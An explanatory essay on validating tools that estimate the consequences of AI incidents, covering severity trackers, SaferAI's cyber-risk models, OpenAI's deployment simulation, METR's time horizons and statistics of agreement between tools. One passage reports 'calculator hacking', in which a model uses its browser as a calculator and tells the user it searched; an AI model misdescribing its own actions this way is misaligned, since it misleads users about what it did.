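# How to validate tools that estimate the consequences of AI incidents

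## What these tools estimate and what it means to validate them

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as a death, stolen money, a wrongful arrest or a fright. Public databases collect reports of these incidents, and a newer group of tools estimates how severe past incidents were, how much damage future ones could do, or how often a new AI system will misbehave once people start using it. Regulators have begun to ask for such estimates. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model their risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the code does not define what those methods are. Validating a tool means finding out whether its estimates are accurate enough to act on.

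*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classes actual harm under AI incidents and potential harm under AI hazards, with "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster" as higher grades of incident. The classification can depend on what counts as harm. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor concerns a Tesla Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, that ran red lights and braked for obstacles that were not there. The monitor classes the ride as an incident because the passenger suffered fear and worry. If fear did not count as harm, the ride would be a hazard, and a tool that rates only incidents would leave it out.

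A risk-assessment tool is any model, scoring scheme or procedure that estimates how likely AI incidents are, how much harm they do, or both. Its consequence estimate is its estimate of how much harm an incident did or would do, such as a severity level, a number of injured people or a sum in dollars. Risk combines the size of the harm with its probability, as in probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries that *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. Many tools estimate only the harm or only its probability.

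### Severity ratings of past incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates events that have already happened. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from the public and from experts. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A large language model reads the reports because there are too many for people to keep up with. Mylius (2025), who designed the tool, described an early version in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. In that version, one call to the model summarises the reports on an incident, lists the harms and sorts the incident into risk categories. A separate call rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms. Mylius withheld the original reports' commentary because it had contributed to wrong ratings.

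The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* sets out the current scale, which rates 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. A full consequence estimate therefore consists of 13 ratings. These should not be added up, because Mylius does not claim that a given level of financial loss is as bad as the same level of physical harm. "Negligible" also covers incidents for which no one reported any harm of that type, so the rating does not distinguish between no harm and no information. The scale leaves out harm that builds up across many events, such as the loss of jobs.

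Small differences in a scale's wording can change an incident's rating. The AI Incident Database has an older scale, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a research centre in Washington), which defines "moderate" harm to include people who were "nearly injured". A near miss that hurt nobody can therefore be correctly rated moderate on that scale and negligible on one that counts only actual harm. Ratings can also change meaning when a scale is revised. According to *Incident Tracker* (2025), the tracker's maintainer replaced scores from 0 to 10 with scores from 1 to 5 in June 2025 and reclassified every incident, so a 4 from before the change doesn't mean the same thing as a 4 from after it.

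### Models of future harm

SaferAI, a research organisation, models damage that has not happened yet. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

**Scenario.** The modellers combine a list of attackers, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with lists of targets and attack methods. Their example lists give 560 combinations. They keep those that are realistic, have been common in the past, and in which AI should make some difference. In one of the nine that remain, a criminal group breaks into a small company through internet-facing software and demands a ransom.

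**Decomposition.** Each scenario splits into four factors: the number of groups that mount such attacks (*N*), the attempts each group makes in a year (*A*), the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success (*D*). The probability splits further into the steps that an attacker must complete, which the modellers take from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. If each *p* is the chance of completing a step given that the previous one succeeded, then

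expected annual loss = *N* × *A* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ) × *D*

For example, suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has three steps that must all succeed, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, so one attempt in twenty succeeds. On average, there are ten successful attacks a year. If each causes a loss of 300,000 dollars, the expected annual loss is 3 million dollars.

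**Baseline without AI.** The 3 million would be the baseline, the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. SaferAI sets the factors using police and government figures, security companies' data, and case studies, mostly from the two or three years before AI use spread among attackers. An outside expert reviews each model.

**Effect of AI.** Nobody can directly observe how much a given AI system raises each factor, so the modellers use test scores as a stand-in. The scores come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. The modellers ask experts what the factor would be if a particular task were the hardest one the AI could reliably solve. For the small-company ransomware model, nine security experts each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those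 two values, then discussed and revised their answers. SaferAI filled in values across the other scenarios using a language model that played five different security experts. In the invented example, suppose the experts think AI would raise attempts from 20 to 30 per group and the chance of the last step from 0.25 to 0.5. Then 300 attempts yield 30 successes, and the expected loss is 9 million dollars, of which AI accounts for 6 million.

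**Aggregation.** Real models use a range for every factor. A Monte Carlo simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, computes the loss, and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible expected losses.

Murray and colleagues state that this spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the factors and leaves out the luck of a particular year. Even if every factor in the example were exactly right, 300 independent attempts with a one-in-ten chance of success would produce anywhere from about 20 to 40 successes in most years, or losses of 6 to 12 million dollars. Someone who treated the spread as a forecast range for next year's loss could therefore reject a good model.

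Multiplying the factors also leaves out links between them. The modellers acknowledge that more groups might attack when attacks succeed more often, and that they do not model this. If doubling the success rate in the example also doubled the number of groups attacking, the estimate would be 18 million. Murray and colleagues call their cyber results illustrative and, for now, advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

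### Predictions of misbehaviour before release

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation estimates how often a model will misbehave, but not how much harm will follow. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's answer, has the unreleased model write a new one, and searches the new answers for misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is the prediction for the released model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, then measured the same behaviours in real traffic.

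One of the behaviours OpenAI tracks across its models is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. Even a precise rate for this behaviour would not measure the harm it does, which may be close to none. Estimating the risk also requires an estimate of the harm per event. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, but a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would still occur about a thousand times in a billion.

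### Verification, validation, agreement and calibration

Verification means checking that a tool computes what its designers intended. Validation means checking that its estimates are accurate enough for a stated use. Agreement is how closely two raters or tools match each other, whether or not either is right. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a tool is well calibrated, events it gives a 10 per cent probability should happen about one time in ten.

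A tool can pass any one of these checks and fail another. For example, a regulator might monitor 100 AI products and use a tool that estimates each product's chance of causing a reported incident this year. Ten products caused incidents last year, so the tool gives every product a 10 per cent chance. This year, ten products again cause incidents. The tool is well calibrated and, on one year's evidence, accurate enough for deciding how many investigators to hire. But it can't help the regulator decide which products to inspect, because it gives every product the same number.

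If a programming error changes the 10 to an 11, the tool fails verification, but the regulator still hires about the same number of investigators. If two rival tools both estimate 30 per cent for every product and their code has no errors, they pass verification and agree perfectly, but both estimates are three times too high. A third tool that estimated 10 per cent would be correct even though it disagreed with both.

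People use the word "validated" for several of these things, so it helps to ask what a developer did. The validation study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measured how well language models' classifications agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers on ten incidents. Murray and colleagues describe their method as "validated through extensive application" to cyber offence. That shows people can carry out the method, but not that its dollar figures are right, and they acknowledge that data on actual AI-related harm are too scarce for easy empirical validation. When OpenAI writes of validating its forecasts, it means comparing them with rates it measured after release.

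### What an estimate can be compared with

The reference is whatever an estimate is compared against. It can be a tool already in use, a group of human raters, or an observed outcome, meaning something that people measured or recorded in the world after the estimate or independently of it.

Only comparison with observed outcomes directly tests a tool's accuracy. An earlier tool may be wrong, and a new one that reuses its data may be wrong in the same way. Human raters can also misjudge, and they can miss the same things the tool misses. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot, the two reviewers were told to use only the incident reports given to the language models, so a false report would have distorted both the reviewers' and the models' assessments.

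For the worst risks, though, there are no outcomes to use. Jackson and colleagues, whose 2026 paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, call testing predictions against observed outcomes the standard method for establishing that a risk model is accurate. Insurers can check flood models against flood records, but nobody can do the same for models of AI catastrophe, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. According to the paper, nobody can show that a model is valid without comparing it to an outcome, and waiting for the outcome defeats the purpose of having the model. The workshop participants did not resolve this problem, but they proposed partial measures, such as testing how sensitive a model is to its inputs or running trials on a single component.

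The same paper finds problems even where harm is common, as with cyberattacks. Sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did, and the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers build AI into everything they do, data on attacks without AI are also becoming harder to find. Losing that baseline makes it harder to tell what AI added.

I would not stretch the workshop's conclusion to every tool, since its subject was catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

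Estimates are harder to validate for rarer events. OpenAI can count a common misbehaviour soon after a model's release. Ransomware losses take a year or more to add up, and the records are messy. For a catastrophe, there may be no record until it is too late to use it.

### Turning an output into a testable claim

An estimate must be falsifiable before it can be compared with outcomes. Murray and colleagues argue for using numbers partly because a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute, whereas a model that predicts a tenfold rise should be reviewed if the rise never appears in yearly loss figures. But a number alone is not enough, because "expected loss 9 million dollars" leaves at least six things unspecified.

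| Part of the claim | What the bare figure leaves open | One way to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Which attacks and which costs count | Ransomware attacks through internet-facing software; ransom, recovery and lost business |
| Population | Whose losses | All firms with fewer than 250 employees in one named country |
| Period | Over what time | Calendar year 2027 |
| Conditions | What must be true for the estimate to apply | Attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system that solves a named benchmark task |
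| Unit | Dollars of what kind, and an average or a single year's total | Total loss in 2026 US dollars, with a mean and a 90 per cent range for that year |
| Intended use | How accurate is accurate enough | Deciding whether to fund a defence programme that pays off if losses exceed 4 million |

The unit of the estimate needs the most care. Thirty attacks a year at 300,000 dollars each give an expected annual loss of 9 million dollars, and so does a 1 per cent yearly chance of a single 900-million-dollar disaster. In the second case, there is about a 90 per cent chance of no loss in ten years, so a decade without one would barely be evidence against the estimate. An estimate such as "a 5 per cent chance that losses exceed 12 million dollars" at least distinguishes the two cases. Some tools give only broad bands, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend orders of magnitude where historical data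 are scarce. If the band runs from 1 to 10 million dollars, an actual loss of 2 million counts as correct, which may or may not be good enough for the defence programme.

Comparing an estimate with actual losses is a fair test only if the estimate's conditions held. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. If safeguards keep most attackers out in 2027 and losses come to 4 million, that does not show that the estimate of 9 million was wrong. But the same reasoning could be used to excuse a bad model after any result, so whoever writes the claim should say in advance how to check whether the condition held.

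The standard a tool must meet depends on its intended use. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models may differ widely in their estimates of annual damage and still rank protective measures in the same order. That ranking may be enough for choosing between measures, but deciding whether an AI system has crossed a legal limit on expected damage requires the dollar figure itself to be accurate.

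Severity ratings need the same detail, even though the incident is over. "Financial loss, level 4" becomes testable once it specifies the incident, the tracker version, the date up to which losses count, and the dollar range level 4 covers. Someone can then check the rating against what the victims lost.

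## Comparing a new tool with an earlier one

The easiest way to test an estimate is usually to compare it with one from the tool already in use, which can produce an estimate for every case, including cases whose true losses nobody will know for years. The comparison shows how estimates would change if people switched tools. How much it shows about the new tool's accuracy depends on what people know about the earlier tool's errors.

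### Setting up the comparison

Both tools must estimate the same quantity. If the earlier tool counts only ransoms and the new one adds recovery costs and lost business, part of the difference between their estimates comes from their definitions. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (Sornette, Davis and colleagues, 2007) sets a stricter condition for physics simulations, requiring two codes to solve the same equations by different methods, not just model the same physical system. Few pairs of AI risk tools could meet that condition, but evaluators can at least use the same event, population, period, conditions and unit for both tools.

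Using the same settings in both tools can make a comparison unfair. *VINE* (2008) compares a program for simulating astrophysical systems with a widely used one called Gadget-2. Both have a setting that controls how accurately they compute gravity, but the same value produces different accuracy in each, so a fair comparison needs different values. A "confidence threshold" of 0.8 could likewise mean different things in two AI severity tools.

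Running the comparison once with each tool's usual inputs and once with a common set can show how much of the gap comes from the inputs. If the estimates are 8 and 14 million dollars with the usual inputs but 8 and 9 million with common ones, most of the gap came from the inputs. *Guidelines for multi-model comparisons of the impact of infectious disease interventions* (den Boon, Jit and colleagues, 2019), requested by a World Health Organization committee, suggests standardising inputs such as the population and the treatment but leaving each model's basic structure alone. Standardising the structure too could turn the models into copies of each other.

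The test cases should cover the range of incidents for which people will use the new tool. A hundred cases of ransomware at small companies show little about which tool better estimates the consequences of an attack on a power grid. Choosing the cases before running either tool stops a developer from dropping those on which the new tool does badly.

Evaluators also need to choose the difference measure and the tolerance (the largest acceptable difference) before anyone sees the results. The tolerance should depend on how large a difference would change the decision. Suppose a defence programme is worth funding if yearly losses exceed 4 million dollars, and the earlier tool estimates 5 million. A new estimate 10 per cent lower, at 4.5 million, would still justify the programme, but one 30 per cent lower, at 3.5 million, would not. In medicine, a professional body sometimes sets the tolerance.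 *Is intra-bladder pressure measurement a reliable indicator for raised intra-abdominal pressure?* reports one such standard for comparing two ways of measuring pressure in the abdomen: the average difference must not exceed 1 mmHg, and the standard deviation of the differences must not exceed 2 mmHg.

Finally, each tool should run several times on the same cases. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) point out that if the old method gives variable readings, even a perfect new method will not agree with it. This matters for tools built on language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt. If the earlier tool rates the same incident 2 on Monday and 4 on Tuesday, a new tool can't match it consistently.

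### Limits of agreement instead of correlation

People often report the correlation between two tools' estimates, but correlation is a poor measure of agreement. Bland and Altman compared a large and a small meter for measuring how fast a person can breathe out, using readings from 17 people. The correlation was 0.94, where 1 is the maximum. But the small meter could read about 80 litres a minute below the large one or 76 above it, which Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use.

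Correlation measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, whichever line that is. If a new tool doubled all of the earlier tool's dollar figures, the correlation would still be 1. Correlation also rises when the cases are more spread out. In the breathing data, it was 0.88 for people with readings below 500 and 0.90 for those above, but 0.94 for everyone together. Losses from AI incidents range from nothing to many millions of dollars, so two tools may correlate strongly just because both can distinguish a small incident from a huge one.

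Bland and Altman recommend looking at the differences themselves. For each case, subtract one method's result from the other's. The mean of these differences shows whether one method tends to read higher, and their standard deviation shows how much the gap varies from case to case. The limits of agreement are then

mean difference ± 2 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them fall within two standard deviations of the mean difference. For the breathing meters, the mean difference was −2.1 and the standard deviation was 38.8, which gives limits of −79.7 and 75.5. The limits are uncertain when there are few cases. With 17 people, the lower limit could plausibly have been anywhere from −114 to −45.

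For losses in dollars, ratios usually work better than differences, because a gap of $1 million is large for a $2 million loss but tiny for a $900 million one. The calculation is the same but uses the logarithms of the estimates, and converting the limits back gives ratios. For one of Bland and Altman's heart measurements, one method's reading would usually be between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other's.

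An example from AI evaluation shows how much a correlation can hide. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons measure capability rather than harm, but comparing versions of the method raises the same problem. METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates from the old and new versions for these seven models.

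| Model | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.98. Measured as ratios, the new estimates are about 4 per cent lower than the old ones on average, but the limits of agreement run from roughly 0.4 to 2.4 times the old estimates. Seven models are too few to calculate these limits precisely. The limits also do not show the main pattern, which is that the estimates fell for the two weakest models and rose for the five stronger ones. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

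That pattern changed the estimated rate of AI progress. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days under the old version and every 131 days under the new one, although METR did not use exactly the same models for both trends. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* explains that limits of agreement assume the mean and spread of the differences stay constant across the range. To address this, Bland and Altman recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two estimates. On such a plot, the two GPT-4 models would sit below zero at one end and the newer models above zero at the other.

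### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Close agreement supports a claim about accuracy only if someone knows how accurate the earlier tool is. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic that mathematicians call the triangle inequality:

|new − truth| ≤ |new − earlier| + |earlier − truth|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference between two numbers, regardless of which is larger. The new tool's error can't be greater than the difference between the two tools' estimates plus the earlier tool's error.

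Suppose the earlier tool estimates a loss of 8 million dollars and the new tool estimates 9 million. If the earlier tool is known to be within 2 million of the truth, the new one must be within 1 + 2 = 3 million of the truth. If nobody knows the earlier tool's error, that error could be any size, so the 1 million difference between the estimates doesn't show how accurate the new tool is.

| Case (millions of dollars) | Earlier tool | New tool | True loss | Gap between tools | New tool's error |
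|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools are close | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| The tools agree and both are badly wrong | 8 | 9 | 20 | 1 | 11 |
| The new tool fails the comparison but is nearly right | 8 | 18 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The tools' estimates are 8 and 9 in both of the first two rows, so someone who saw only the estimates could not tell those rows apart. In the third row, the new tool would fail a comparison with the earlier one at a tolerance of 3 million, even though the new tool's error is 2 million and the earlier tool's is 12 million.

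Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the earlier tool gives 8 million and the new one gives 18 million, at least one must be wrong by 5 million or more. If the earlier tool is within 2 million of the truth, the true figure is between 6 and 10 million, so the new estimate is at least 8 million too high. *On Validating an Astrophysical Simulation Code* similarly says that tests comparing simulations can only indicate possible problems.

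Evaluators usually measure the earlier tool's error by comparing its estimates with observed outcomes, and the result applies only to cases like the ones they compared. A tool that was within 2 million for ransomware at small companies could be wrong by any amount for an attack on a hospital network. When errors are expressed as ratios, they multiply. If the earlier estimate is within a factor of 2 of the truth and the new one is within a factor of 1.5 of the earlier one, the new one is within a factor of 3 of the truth.

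The guarantee also weakens with each new version. Suppose the first version is within 2 million of the true value and each later version is within 1 million of the one before. The second version is then guaranteed only to be within 3 million of the true value, the third within 4 million and the fourth within 5 million. The fourth version could therefore be too inaccurate for a decision that the first was accurate enough to support. Comparing every version with the first as well would at least show whether the estimates have drifted.

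### Why Sandia's researchers rejected comparison as validation

*On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, a 2003 Sandia National Laboratories report by Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, formally defines comparing codes as the "Code Comparison Principle" and calls the use of code comparisons for validation "improper and dangerous". *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) requires validation to use experimental data. A comparison between two programs involves no such data, so by this standard it can't validate either of them.

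Comparing a new tool with an earlier one is dangerous when it replaces verification or validation. According to Sornette and colleagues, the Sandia report is so negative about comparing codes because people commonly did this instead of real verification or validation, and had nothing independent to compare either code with. This matters most when the stakes are high, as with the systems Oberkampf and Trucano have in mind, which include a nuclear weapon in a transport accident and the containment building of a nuclear power plant.

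Trucano and colleagues accept that comparison may help with verification, which is checking whether a program computes what it should. They set out the minimum process they think a comparison needs to be of any benefit, but they argue that better tests should come first. Oberkampf and Trucano recommend such tests, in which the right answer is already known. Sometimes a classical formula gives the answer. In the "method of manufactured solutions", the tester picks an answer first and works backwards to a problem that has it.

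The same kind of test works for an AI risk tool that multiplies factors. Given the baseline figures from the earlier ransomware example, the tool should produce an expected annual loss of 3 million dollars. If it produces 30 million, it has a fault. If one tool produced 3 million and another produced 30 million, comparing them would not show which was wrong.

*Summary and report Working Group 6* (2018), from a conference on particle accelerators, explains that full theoretical solutions exist only for very simplified cases, and researchers want simulations for the cases that lack them. The working group sees code comparison as a way to check that programs implement the theory consistently, but says that only experiments can show whether the programs include all the physics that matters.

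Sornette and colleagues partly defend comparing one tool with another. They liken it to a statistical test between two hypotheses, which can favour one code over the other but can't show that the favoured one is valid. However, they accept checking a rough model against a more detailed one if someone has validated the detailed model against real-world data. The triangle inequality gives the same result, because the detailed model's error is then known. A regulator could therefore check a quick scoring tool against a slow, detailed loss model if the detailed model had predicted actual losses well.

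### How far the argument applies to AI risk tools

The central objection applies here in full. The inequality is arithmetic, so it holds for dollars lost to ransomware as well as for the temperature of a gas.

The argument about verification applies less well to AI risk tools. When two physics codes solve the same equations, which have a right answer, a large gap suggests that at least one program has a fault or is running at too coarse a resolution. Two AI risk tools may both compute exactly what their designers intended and still disagree, because one assumes more attackers or a higher cost per attack, so their disagreement is weak evidence of a software fault. However, if a team moves the same model from a spreadsheet to a new program, any gap beyond rounding and random variation means that one of the two has a mistake.

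Sandia's ranking of tests also depends on there being a better test than comparison. There is one for a loss formula, but a language model that rates severity has no equation to solve. Its developers can still test it on invented reports with obvious answers, such as one in which a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg and nothing else happens. The right answer is harder to determine for realistic reports, so an earlier tool may be one of the few references available.

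Comparing a tool with an earlier one is no substitute for testing it against real-world evidence, even when the tool estimates the consequences of an AI catastrophe. The 2007 report dealt with systems that nobody can ever test physically in fully representative conditions. It still called for computer simulations of those systems to meet a higher standard of credibility than before, and it recommended experiments on the building blocks. The lack of outcomes for a whole AI catastrophe is likewise a reason to test parts of the model against real-world evidence.

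In medicine, Bland and Altman allow a new method of measurement to replace an old one if the two agree closely enough, even when the true values are unknown. They conclude only that the methods are interchangeable. Close agreement gives users nearly as good a reason to trust the new method as they had to trust the old one, so it gives them no reason if they never had a good one to begin with. A developer whose new ransomware model produces estimates within 10 per cent of the old model's can therefore claim that it may replace the old model, but needs other evidence to claim that it is accurate.

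### What comparison is good for

**Finding faults.** Astrophysicists have had good results from comparing codes on simple problems first. *Grand challenges in protoplanetary disc modelling* (2016) describes StarBench, a series of workshops that make such comparisons. At the first one, in 2013, every code passed the tests that involved only the flow of gas. When the participants added radiation, the codes generally gave different results, even for how a region of ionised gas grows around a star surrounded by uniform hydrogen. Because the simpler tests had gone well, the researchers knew roughly where to look for the cause, and investigating it improved their understanding of that basic problem.

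Anyone comparing AI risk tools can likewise compare the factors as well as the final loss, because two tools can give the same total but different estimates of what a change would achieve. Suppose one tool assumes ten criminal groups with a one-in-twenty success rate, and another assumes five groups with a one-in-ten rate. If everything else is the same, both give an expected annual loss of 3 million dollars. But if the police break up one group, the expected loss falls by 300,000 dollars in the first tool and 600,000 in the second.

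Comparing a tool's results with its own past results can also catch accidental changes. *On Validating an Astrophysical Simulation Code* describes FLASH, a simulation program whose developers run comparison tests every night. The developers of an AI severity tool could have it rate a fixed set of incidents again whenever the provider of the underlying language model updates the model. If the ratings shift, someone should investigate before the tool rates new incidents.

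When a tool changes, its users need to know whether a jump in its estimates reflects a change in the world or the change in the tool. METR changed both its set of tasks and the software that runs them. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Two of the models scored significantly higher with the old software. It then ran three models on the new tasks with both versions, and the estimates hardly differed. For example, o3 had a time horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the new tasks and from random variation.

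METR did not re-test the oldest models, so it combined their old estimates with the new estimates for later models. The doubling time across the combined series, which starts in 2019, stayed at 196 days. Someone who looked only at that figure would have missed the change in the trend since 2023.

Comparing two versions of a tool also can't expose an error that both share. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in the way METR fitted its curves. Fixing it in March 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. Both versions contained the mistake when METR compared them in January.

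**Explaining disagreements.** In the same analysis, METR fitted several curves to the results for one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Reasonable choices of curve changed the estimated time horizon by a factor of about 1.5, but this comparison did not show which curve was best. To find out, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the actual results on the missing family. A curve whose steepness was the same for every AI model made the best predictions.

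*The Cosmic Code Comparison Project* (2007) similarly aimed to describe how the results of codes that simulate the universe differed, find the causes and, where possible, reduce the differences. The most direct way to compare two AI risk tools is to swap one input or assumption at a time. If giving the new tool the earlier tool's cost per attack closes most of the gap between their results, the next step is to find out which cost figure has better evidence.

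Comparing a tool with another one provides some check when there are no outcomes to test it against. Public health has the most experience with such comparisons. Governments must choose between vaccination programmes before anyone can see the results, and different models can support different choices. A review that den Boon and colleagues cite found 115 multi-model comparisons for vaccines alone. The WHO's advisory committee recommends using several models to inform a policy decision, and some comparisons have led the WHO to change its advice. *Report from the World Health Organization's Immunization and Vaccines-related Implementation Research Advisory* describes a 2025 comparison in which modellers used two models to help the WHO prioritise malaria programmes when money is short.

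*Grounds for trust* (2019), a philosophy paper, argues that validating simulations does not depend only on empirical data. It cites work in which researchers used different simulations to support each other's reliability, where the simulations matched on key variables as well as on final results. Matching on both is a stricter test than matching on totals alone, and the two tools that both gave 3 million dollars for different reasons would fail it. But two models can match on every variable and be wrong about all of them, so how much confidence their agreement adds depends on whether they could share the same errors.

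The health guidelines advise modellers to publish each model's results separately, with its own range of uncertainty, and to combine the results only if all the models support the same policy. If one tool estimates ransomware losses at 6 million dollars and another at 15 million, and the defence programme pays off when losses exceed 4 million, the choice of tool does not affect the decision, although both estimates could still be far too high.

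Comparing models can also make them less useful as checks on each other. Den Boon and colleagues warn that groups may adjust their assumptions after discussing them, so the models are no longer fully independent. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision*, which discusses models of HIV prevention, warns against "groupthink", in which modellers discard potentially valid assumptions for the sake of agreement.

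### When the new tool disagrees

A rule that rejects any new tool outside the tolerance would encourage the same behaviour. If a new tool estimates a loss of 18 million dollars and the earlier one estimates 8 million, the developer could pass by adjusting the new tool until it gives 9 million. If the true loss is 20 million, this would make an accurate tool inaccurate. Oberkampf and Trucano describe a similar habit among engineers, who often adjust a model's parameters when its results match experiments poorly. They warn that this rarely addresses the model's underlying weaknesses.

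The cases outside the tolerance are more useful as a list to investigate. The developer can first rule out differences in definitions and inputs, then find the factor that accounts for most of the gap between the two tools' estimates. If the earlier tool's designers deliberately set its estimates high, an accurate new tool should give lower ones. For the gaps that remain, someone should look for cases where the victims' losses are on record and check which tool's estimate was closer.

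## Finding errors inherited from earlier tools

A new tool can agree with an earlier one because it inherited the earlier tool's mistakes. Suppose an earlier ransomware model puts the average cost of a successful attack at 300,000 dollars when the true average is 450,000, and the developers of a new model copy the 300,000. With 30 successful attacks a year, both models estimate an annual loss of 9 million dollars, so they agree perfectly even though the true figure is 13.5 million.

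An inherited error is one that a tool takes from an earlier tool's data, assumptions, labels, code or underlying AI model. Such errors are rarely visible in the outputs alone, so the search for them has to start by tracing where the tool's inputs came from.

### Data, parameters and code

Two tools that draw on the same records share the gaps in those records. The MIT tracker rates incidents from the AI Incident Database, so a second tool built on that database would miss the same unreported incidents.

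Language models may also pick up errors from the human writing they learn from. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three models' forecasts with those of people on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, when hardly anyone could have copied a chatbot, the models' average errors on five topics correlated at 0.87 with the human errors on the same topics. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases. The evidence is thin, because there were only five topics, and a run of surprising events in one topic would push both sets of errors in the same direction even if the models had inherited nothing.

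A tool that reuses an earlier tool's formula also inherits its simplifications. When a risk model lists several ways for an attacker to complete a step, modellers normally add a "leak" term, which is the chance of succeeding in some way that nobody listed. Murray and colleagues explain that they set this term to zero to keep SaferAI's first models simple. If two listed methods succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. A leak of 0.1 would raise it to about 0.50, so anyone who copied the formula without reading the explanation would also underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

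Code can carry errors in the same way. METR's curve-fitting mistake, which was in both versions of its time-horizon method, is a documented case.

### Scales and weights

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to score security risks in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a command line. The specification for version 0.8 builds on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate the severity of individual flaws from 0 to 10. AIVSS adds ten factors that can amplify a risk when an agent is involved. *AI Security*, a page by the security company Spektion, describes the AIVSS score as a combination of a flaw's CVSS base score and a score for the agent. An error in the base score can therefore carry through to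 the AIVSS score.

At least three criticisms of CVSS are relevant to AIVSS. One is that CVSS scores rank flaws without measuring how much worse one is than another, so an 8 need not be twice as bad as a 4. Arithmetic on such scores can mislead. Suppose one agent has flaws scored 9 and 1, and another has two flaws scored 6. The second agent has the higher average, but if a 9 typically leads to a hundred times the loss of a 6, the first agent is far more dangerous. OWASP's specification includes a caveat about this difference between ordinal and interval scales, but the scores are still ordinal.

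Another criticism, from Spektion, is that traditional scores rate a flaw in isolation, whereas the risk from an agent depends on what it can do and what it can access. This criticism applies only partly here, because the amplifying factors exist to address it.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that cybersecurity frameworks, including CVSS, were designed for human attackers whose abilities change slowly, and that they can't model AI progress that makes a flaw easier to exploit. A flaw that scored low because only a few experts could exploit it may deserve a higher score once an AI system can exploit it too. If nobody updates the base score, AIVSS inherits the outdated judgement.

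Early drafts of AIVSS may have borrowed even more directly from CVSS. According to an unsigned Starlog summary, which deserves some caution, one draft kept CVSS's numerical weights unchanged, including 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.2 for one that needs physical access. Anyone checking an AIVSS score should record which versions of AIVSS and CVSS produced it.

### Labels, benchmarks and anchors

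Some tools treat another tool's output as fact. SaferAI's experts, for example, work from benchmark tasks ranked by difficulty. Where a benchmark has no natural measure of difficulty, a language model ranks the tasks. SaferAI combines three of the model's rankings, made by scoring each task separately, by repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. If the model ranks a task wrongly, the experts start with misleading information about the AI's abilities. SaferAI reports a high correlation between the rankings and those of human experts.

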